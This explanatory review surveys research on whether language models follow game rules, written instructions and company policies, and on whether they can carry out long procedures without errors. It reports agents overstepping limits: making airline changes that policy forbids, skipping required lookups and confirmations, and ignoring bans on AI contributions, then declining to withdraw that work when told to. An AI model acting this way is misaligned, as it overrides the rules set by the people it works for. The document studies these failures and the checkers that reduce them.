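A model playing a whole game can fail for reasons that have little to do with chess. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it had to phrase the request exactly. It lost the game after three failed attempts at a step or ten exchanges without a move.

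Errors of this kind ended 71.9% of the games played by ordinary models and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. Most of the mistakes were replies that the software could not interpret, so these figures are not rates of rule-breaking in chess. In a breakdown covering 76 models, there were about 123 such replies for every 1,000 moves, compared with 75 illegal moves. Models sometimes made illegal moves even when they already had the list of legal ones.

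DeepSeek-R1 illustrates how format errors can hide ability. On its own, it played 62.4% of its games to a natural end. Kolasani and colleagues also tested it with two other models proposing replies alongside it and GPT-4.1 turning the proposals into a final reply. With this setup, every game reached a natural end and the score against the random opponent nearly doubled. GPT-4.1 may have corrected some poor moves as well as the formatting, so the improvement cannot be attributed to formatting alone.

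The researchers also tested two reasoning models, both at low effort, without the list of legal moves. Their score counts a draw as half a win. Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, so it had relied heavily on the list. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell only from 95.0% to 86.7%, a difference of two and a half wins in 30 games, which could easily be chance. The way the board was written made a bigger difference to o4-mini. It scored 95.0% with a FEN string but 73.3% with a diagram made of chess symbols, even though it could ask for the legal moves in both cases. Tests that use a single notation, like those by Pleiss and colleagues, may therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's grasp of the rules.

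*LLM CHESS* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them could already finish games reliably. OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won every game against the random opponent, so it never lost one through an invalid reply.

### Rules in the prompt and rules from training

Models playing chess draw on what they learned in training, whereas *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) put the rules of the dice game Ludo in the prompt, along with the position of every piece and the dice roll. The model had to choose which of its four pieces to move, without a list of legal moves. Two of the six models, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, broke the rules less than 1% of the time. Qwen-Plus did so on 4% of boards, Llama 4 Scout on 8%, Gemma 3 12B on 10% and the small Qwen 2.5 7B on about 40%. These rates are hard to compare with those for chess, because with at most four pieces to choose from, even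 a careless guess is often legal.

As in chess, the errors in Ludo were concentrated. A Ludo piece must reach the finish on an exact roll. Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move on 43% of the boards that tested this rule, but on 3% or fewer of every other kind. Its 4% average doesn't show this difference, and tests on ordinary boards alone would have missed the problem.

A model trained on a game can still break its rules in some positions. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained tiny language models only on chess positions paired with the best move. On a set of checkmate puzzles, the model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, while the model trained on positions from games between chess engines did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the gap to the type of position in the training data, but the second model was also trained on fewer than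 55,000 positions, so the amount of data may explain much of the gap.

Software can enforce the rules even if the model has not learned them. Tang gave the same puzzles to RedPajama 3B, an older general-purpose model, which produced a legal move 19.3% of the time with one attempt and 50.8% with ten. When a program checked each attempt and gave the model feedback on its errors, the figure rose to 95.3%. The checks make the whole system more reliable, but that does not mean the model has learned to follow the rules.

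### Recent models without a list of legal moves

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to testing strong models with their usual settings. It describes a platform on which models play one another at chess, poker and a party game about deception. Eleven leading models of February 2026 played chess, with 40 games for each pair. They predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results do not show how often the two newer models break the rules.

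On every turn, a model received the position as a FEN string and the full list of earlier moves, but no list of legal moves. If its answer was invalid, the software flagged it without giving a reason, and the model had three more tries. It lost the game if all three failed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report how many retries each model needed per game. This count includes badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones, so it is an upper limit on the number of illegal moves.

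The best player, Gemini 3 Pro, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average. If a game lasts 40 moves a side, that is less than one invalid answer in 200 moves. GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one retry per game, while o3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast needed between about 0.5 and 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten.

These results look far better than the 50% to 70% failure rates on random boards, but the two tests differ. In *Game Arena*, the positions arose from real play, the models could use the move history to work out where the pieces were, and most positions did not involve a check. The models also ran at their providers' default settings. Some models reason by default and others only on request, as Hu and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the defaults may explain part of the gap between the strongest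 and weakest players.

Even in these games, errors became more common as the positions moved away from familiar openings. For models that needed many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and became confused as the positions grew more complicated. One of the most frequent errors was responding to a check with a move that left the king under attack. Nearly all of GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards at moderate effort also came in positions where the king was in check.

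## Do models obey written instructions and policies?

Instructions in a prompt are harder to follow than the rules of chess, and a model can break them for reasons that don't arise in chess. The instructions are in ordinary language, which is less exact than chess rules, and a prompt may contain dozens of them. The user may also want something an instruction forbids, whereas an honest chess opponent never asks a player to break a rule.

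### Instructions that a program can check

The simplest tests use instructions that software can verify. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) identifies 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Its benchmark, IFEval, has about 500 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions. The newer IFBench has 58 types and is harder, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). FollowBench includes style and content requirements, which a program cannot check, so it relies on an LLM judge.

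The best models of 2025 scored above 95% on IFEval. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would still comply when the request changed slightly. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants to each of 541 prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Some variants rephrase the request, some change the requirement (to "around 450 words", for example), and some add an unrelated formatting instruction that the scoring program does not check. A model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

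GPT-5, with reasoning on, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the sets of ten. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. If GPT-5's errors had been independent, it would have passed only 66% of the sets, so its failures were concentrated in certain sets.

The type of change also mattered. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings 90.4% of the time, but the original and all three versions with an added instruction only 86.5%. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures.

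### Company policies

Other rules govern what a model does rather than the form of its answer. RuLES (2023) was an early test of simple rules of this kind. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) groups it with benchmarks that put the rules directly in the prompt.

*τ-bench* does this too, but its rules apply throughout a long conversation. The agent receives a policy document and tools that can read or change a company's database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The designers wrote each script so that the policy allows only one correct outcome.

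*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 separate rules in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. For 29 of them, a checker needs both the agent's database command and either the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup to tell whether the agent complied.

A typical task could go wrong as follows:

1. A customer asks to move a flight to another day. The agent asks for the customer's ID, looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket.
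2. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, so the agent should refuse. It can offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, but only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason.
3. The customer insists, and the agent uses the tool that changes flights. The tool accepts the request, because it does not enforce this rule. The policy warns that the agent has to check.
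4. The database now contains a change that should not be there. It no longer matches the expected final state, so the agent fails the task.

Some violations don't show up in the database. The agent must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. An agent that cancels and rebooks correctly without asking can still pass, because the database looks right. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *PROBE* about agents that reveal an internal fare code while completing a booking.

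Models often skip required steps. Kang and colleagues found that, on tasks that called for a change to the database, GPT-5.4 made 33.8% of its changes without first doing a required lookup. The figure was 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 35% of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks on a single attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort. The comparison is rough because the agent software differed.

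τ²-bench also checks statements about the conversation, and it adds a telecom domain in which only the customer can carry out some of the steps, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains. Kang and colleagues ran three models four times on each of its 50 airline tasks. In 24 tasks the right response was to refuse, and in the other 26 it was to make a permitted change. They then repeated the test with PolicyGuard, a checker that reviews each change before it takes effect.

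| Model | Checker | Single attempts (pass^1) | All four attempts (pass^4) | Refusal tasks passed all four times | Change tasks passed all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 64.0% | 46% | 18 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 71.0% | 58% | 24 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 81.5% | 72% | 23 of 24 | 13 of 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 84.5% | 78% | 24 of 24 | 15 of 26 |
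| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70.0% | 48% | 18 of 24 | 6 of 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 69.5% | 60% | 24 of 24 | 6 of 26 |

Without the checker, GPT-5.4's two scores differed by 18 points because it solved some tasks on some runs and failed them on others. Its pass^4 was 59.6% on the retail tasks and 19.3% on the telecom tasks.

An agent can fail a task by choosing the wrong flight or miscalculating a price as well as by breaking a rule, so these scores do not measure how often agents break rules. The three models are also older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 follow a policy.

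### Could the agents apply the rules all along?

PolicyGuard is a separate call to a language model, which in the main experiment was the same model as the agent. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, PolicyGuard rereads the conversation and the policy and goes through a checklist for that type of change. It allows the change or blocks it with a message to the agent about what is missing. With PolicyGuard, pass^4 rose by 12 points for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

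The checker used the same conversation and policy as the agent. With it, all three models passed every refusal task on all four attempts, whereas without it GPT-5.4 and Gemini had each failed six of those tasks at least once. Both could evidently apply the relevant rules when asked about one specific action, so they seem to have the ability but use it unreliably. A weaker checker also helped. When GPT-5.4 mini checked GPT-5.4's actions, pass^4 rose from 46% to 52%.

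The full improvement came only when a separate call worked through a checklist of specific questions. A checker with the policy but no checklist raised pass^4 by only 2 points for each model (one task out of 50), so rereading alone doesn't explain the improvement. When GPT-5.4 had the checklist but reviewed its own actions within the same role, the gain was 4 points. The agent may therefore have been able to answer the questions but not reliably generate them on its own.

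The evidence is much weaker for tasks that require a change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini passed no more of these with the checker than without it, and Sonnet passed two more. GPT-5.4 gained just one task out of 114 in each of the other two domains. The airline gains amount to only six, three and six tasks. Kang and colleagues found a statistically significant effect when they pooled the models, but several of the results for individual models could be due to chance.

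### Project instruction files

Coding agents also work under written rules. Human programmers learn a project's conventions gradually through code review, but an agent often starts without that history. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) explains that many projects therefore write their conventions down in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Agent software typically loads these files at the start of each session.

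Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared these files with the code that agents had contributed to 268 projects. They used a language model to extract the instructions and write a script to check each one. They could not check many instructions this way, such as "run the linter", because they leave no trace in the finished code. For the 2,053 that they could check, average compliance was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the rest.

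That split may partly come from the scripts. Of the 94 scripts the researchers inspected, only 71.3% correctly implemented the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a requirement, such as requiring one particular filename. Such a script would fail every contribution, as if agents never followed the instruction. Other scripts passed code too easily. Because there were errors in both directions, the reported rate of non-compliance could be too high or too low, although Voria and colleagues call it a minimum. Also, a quarter of the instructions applied to only one contribution, so each of these could score only 0% or 100%.

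Agents may also break a rule because they never read it. Yang and colleagues gave four models 106 issues to fix in projects that have rules about AI contributions. Some ban such contributions, and others require the contributor to disclose the use of AI, run certain tests or leave a step to a human. Many of these rules were in files that the software does not load automatically. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs, and in 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had not opened it.

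Quoting the disclosure rule in a file that the agent did load raised disclosure from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Quoting the rule about tests made almost no difference. However, all four models ran the required tests at least 90% of the time after a single message that named the broken rule.

As with the airline tasks, a check outside the agent can help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that converts the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

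### Four causes of a violation

**The model stops applying the rule** after following it at first, even though the rule is still in the prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) studied this with the rule that every new or modified function must begin with the comment "// @tracked", which leaves almost nothing to interpret. In 1,650 sessions with Claude models, the comment never appeared without the instruction. With the instruction, compliance in the main experiments was mostly between 60% and 70%. Neither the file's length (25 or 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, nor a contradiction in another file had a detectable effect.

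Compliance did fall as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, which would take a 70% chance to about 69%. The decline varied greatly by task. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth and later ones. A login task showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

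**The model misreads the rule.** GPT-5.4 wrote PolicyGuard's checklist from the airline policy, and Kang and colleagues compared the two by hand. The checklist stated 34 of the 43 rules exactly, covered eight partly and omitted one. It also listed three free bags for some passengers when the policy allows four, and added two requirements that are not in the policy.

Sensitivity to wording may be another sign of misreading. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a similar comment rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks and worded it four ways. The direct version began "Add the comment", the second added a reason, the third began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the fourth was a prohibition beginning "Never". A session counted as compliant only if every new or modified function had the comment.

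| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions require the same thing, but Sonnet 5's compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether the condition applies. The experiment cannot show whether a model misunderstood a sentence or understood it and failed to act on it. It also used only one sentence per style. The last two models ran in different agent software from the Claude models, which may explain part of their very low scores.

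**The rule conflicts with what the user wants.** In the study by Yang and colleagues, some requests to fix a problem came from projects that ban AI contributions. No agent refused on its own. When the researchers quoted the ban in the instruction file, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other models never did. The researchers then told agents that had broken the ban to withdraw their work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none of 30, although GPT-5.5 ran the required tests more reliably than any other model.

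Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept rules that add to their work but resist rules that would undo it. In the initial failures to refuse, the user had asked for a fix and nothing left the test environment, so an agent might reasonably have treated the fix as a draft for the user. Without a reminder, agents had also rarely opened the file containing the rule, so those runs provide little evidence of how they handle a conflict between the rule and the request. The draft explanation is less convincing once a message had quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw. Agents then had the ban in front of them and usually still put the task first, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the rule.

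**Models sometimes break a rule because they cannot see a fact needed to apply it.** *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) isolates this cause with a benchmark called PhantomPolicy. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see, but neither its name nor anything the tools return indicates this. The assistant shares all three files.

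PhantomPolicy has 60 cases like this and 60 safe ones built around similar actions. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. They also mishandled two to eight of the safe ones.

Even a perfect reasoner could not reliably tell a restricted file from an ordinary one given only what the models saw, so these failures should not count as careless reasoning. It could ask the user before sharing anything, but that would also delay safe requests, and the user may not know about the restriction either.

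Wu and Gong also built Sentinel, a rule-based program with access to the hidden facts. It judged 93% of the cases correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that looked only at the content. The hidden facts were therefore enough to settle most cases, although this does not show whether the models would have used them correctly if given them.

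## Can models carry out a long procedure without a slip?

A booking change or a chess move takes only a few steps, but some procedures take thousands. If every step has to be right, even a low error rate per step will usually spoil the result.

Researchers often study this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

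If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. This is the same calculation as pass^k, with steps in place of attempts. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time will complete the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time.

| Success per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
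| 99.9% | 97% | 36% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 99.9999% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 35% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. A model that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on an ordinary benchmark, but it lets the model complete ten times as many steps.

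The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that one error does not affect the next, and that the model never corrects itself. A model will do better than the formula predicts if it corrects its mistakes, and worse if an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Uneven difficulty also matters, because a single step with a 50% success rate caps the whole procedure at 50%, however reliable the other steps are.

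### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published the best-known study of this kind of failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- *Tower of Hanoi*, as described above.
- *Checker Jumping*, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. A checker can only slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour. With n of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
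- *River Crossing*, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World*, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also tested the reasoning model o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code.

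On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but unexpectedly began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. This effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

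In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added the solution procedure to the Tower of Hanoi prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

A constant rate of slips cannot explain these results, and something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 97%, its success rate per move was about 99.9%. At that rate, it would have had a 78% chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks. Instead, its first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50. Claude also got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

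### The dispute over the puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. Its most damaging point was that Apple had given models a score of zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Apple had used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, which can't be solved that way with six or more pairs.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran into output limits or stopped before reaching them. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list of Hanoi moves and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". But Lawsen's own arithmetic shows that the hard limit did not cause the collapse in accuracy. At about ten tokens per move, the list for twelve disks takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, and accuracy had collapsed well before that. In an earlier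 version of the reply, Lawsen put the limit at about seven disks, assuming that the models rewrote the whole list at every step, but corrected this after readers objected.

The last objection was that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution is more tedious than difficult. Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step, and Apple's prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length.

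Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. They kept their conclusions, and pointed out that most models failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also noted that models made their first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi long before they could have run out of space. Stopping early would explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move 40 moves into the puzzle.

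To test whether random sampling caused the errors, the team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. The model still collapsed at eight disks, scoring slightly below the 18.2% it had reached with normal sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not compounding errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong and a long solution has more chances for such mistakes.

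In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so output length cannot be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They rarely made an illegal move, but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

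The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. That version takes 197 crossings but is simple, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeatedly. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which leaves very few safe moves. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple had used for two and three pairs. The early failures that Apple stressed in its revision may therefore reflect the models it tested more than reasoning models in general.

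Of Apple's results, the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi has held up best, at least for early-2025 models working without tools. The models' reasoning also did get shorter, but it is unclear why. They may have been abbreviating, or the cause may be the training quirk that Bubeck blames for Apple's results.

The experiment with the supplied procedure is weaker evidence than it seems. The models probably already had the solution to the Tower of Hanoi, which is very well known, so including it in the prompt would have added little. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, where supplying a procedure also failed to help. But that procedure was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

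### Long tasks with nothing to work out

A model can fail a long task because it has a bad plan or because it makes a mistake in carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model correctly added the right number to its own previous total, so one mistake did not make every later turn wrong.

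With reasoning off, all but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model in the main experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. This could have been because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still a little lower than at the start, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This probably happens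 because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they also became less accurate when the history contained errors.

With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models in this experiment stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right result rather than to continue the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model starts each turn afresh. Deleting old turns entirely helped models without reasoning too, but this works only when the model needs just the latest total. Asking a model to recheck its earlier work helped much less, because the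 rechecking used up space and introduced new mistakes.

In a separate test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single reply. Without writing any steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. At the same accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error for every 10,000 numbers.

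This undermines the broad reading of Apple's results, because models can fail at a long task even when they have a correct plan and know how to do every step. However, adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs by AI agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that this judgment was partly subjective.

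### Writing a program instead

A model can write a program to carry out a long series of steps instead of working through them itself. Lawsen asked several 2025 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the solution to a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

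The program can be short because the procedure calls itself to move all but the largest disk, moves the largest, and then calls itself again to move the rest. The model has to write a few lines correctly, and the computer repeats them without error.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that this tests something else. They compare it to a student using software in an integration exam, and note that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a procedure by itself, or devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle. But the programs show that the models could state the procedure exactly, so it is hard to attribute their failures on large puzzles to not understanding it.

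### A million steps without an error

Some long jobs cannot be handed to an ordinary program, because each step requires a language model. An example is sorting a million letters of complaint by what the writers want. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, developed a method for such cases, called MAKER, and tested it on a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning. It works as follows:

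1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but nothing else from the history. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
3. The software keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. It then uses the winning position for the next call.

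The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), where k is the lead in votes an answer needs to win. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting.

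Voting works only if the model's errors differ from one attempt to the next. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

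Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their adding task. One likely reason for the difference is that their model still had its earlier answers in its context, whereas MAKER gives the model a fresh start on every move. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so a move in a twenty-disk puzzle is apparently no harder than one in a small puzzle if the model is given the correct position. The models Apple tested had to keep track of the position themselves over hundreds of moves, which may be why they slipped sooner on larger puzzles.

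The method takes a lot of computation, with at least three model calls for each of a million moves. Someone must also first divide the task into small steps and supply a strategy that works. Meyerson and colleagues say that their experiment tests execution rather than insight, and that it remains open which important problems can be divided this way.

### Tasks that take people days

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seem to contradict all this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable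 answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and they estimate it now doubles every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can still be unreliable, because it fails half the tasks of that length. If the risk of failure built up evenly over time, the same model would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting just under 9 hours and 99% of tasks lasting about 23 minutes. In practice, task length can drop more sharply than this as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures in which GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, where an even build-up of risk would predict 44 minutes.

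Results on individual tasks show the same gap. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

The time a person needs for a task also differs from the number of steps in it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. If only the number of steps mattered, difficulty should have risen throughout.

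The biggest difference is probably that agents can fix most mistakes in software. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, and it can write a script for any repetitive part of the job. In Apple's experiments, the models could not use tools, and a single illegal move meant failure. Those models were also more than a year older than the best ones in METR's latest tests. The formula for compounding errors helps explain how horizons can grow so fast, since halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete.

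The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

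Horizons on test tasks may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios suggest that success on well-defined tasks carries over only partly to messier ones. They do not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements and the companies' tasks were different.

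METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Tasks like these give no equivalent of an error message, so an agent that makes an early mistake may continue without detecting it.

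## Do models contradict themselves?

Models contradict themselves both between answers and within a single chain of thought, and researchers test for the two separately.

### Checks between answers

To find contradictions between answers, researchers ask questions that are logically connected:

- *Negation.* A model that answers yes to a claim should answer no to its denial. If it gives probabilities, the two should add up to 1.
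- *Swapped order.* As in the example of Lena and Omar, a model should not say that each of two people is taller than the other, however plausible its rationale for each answer.
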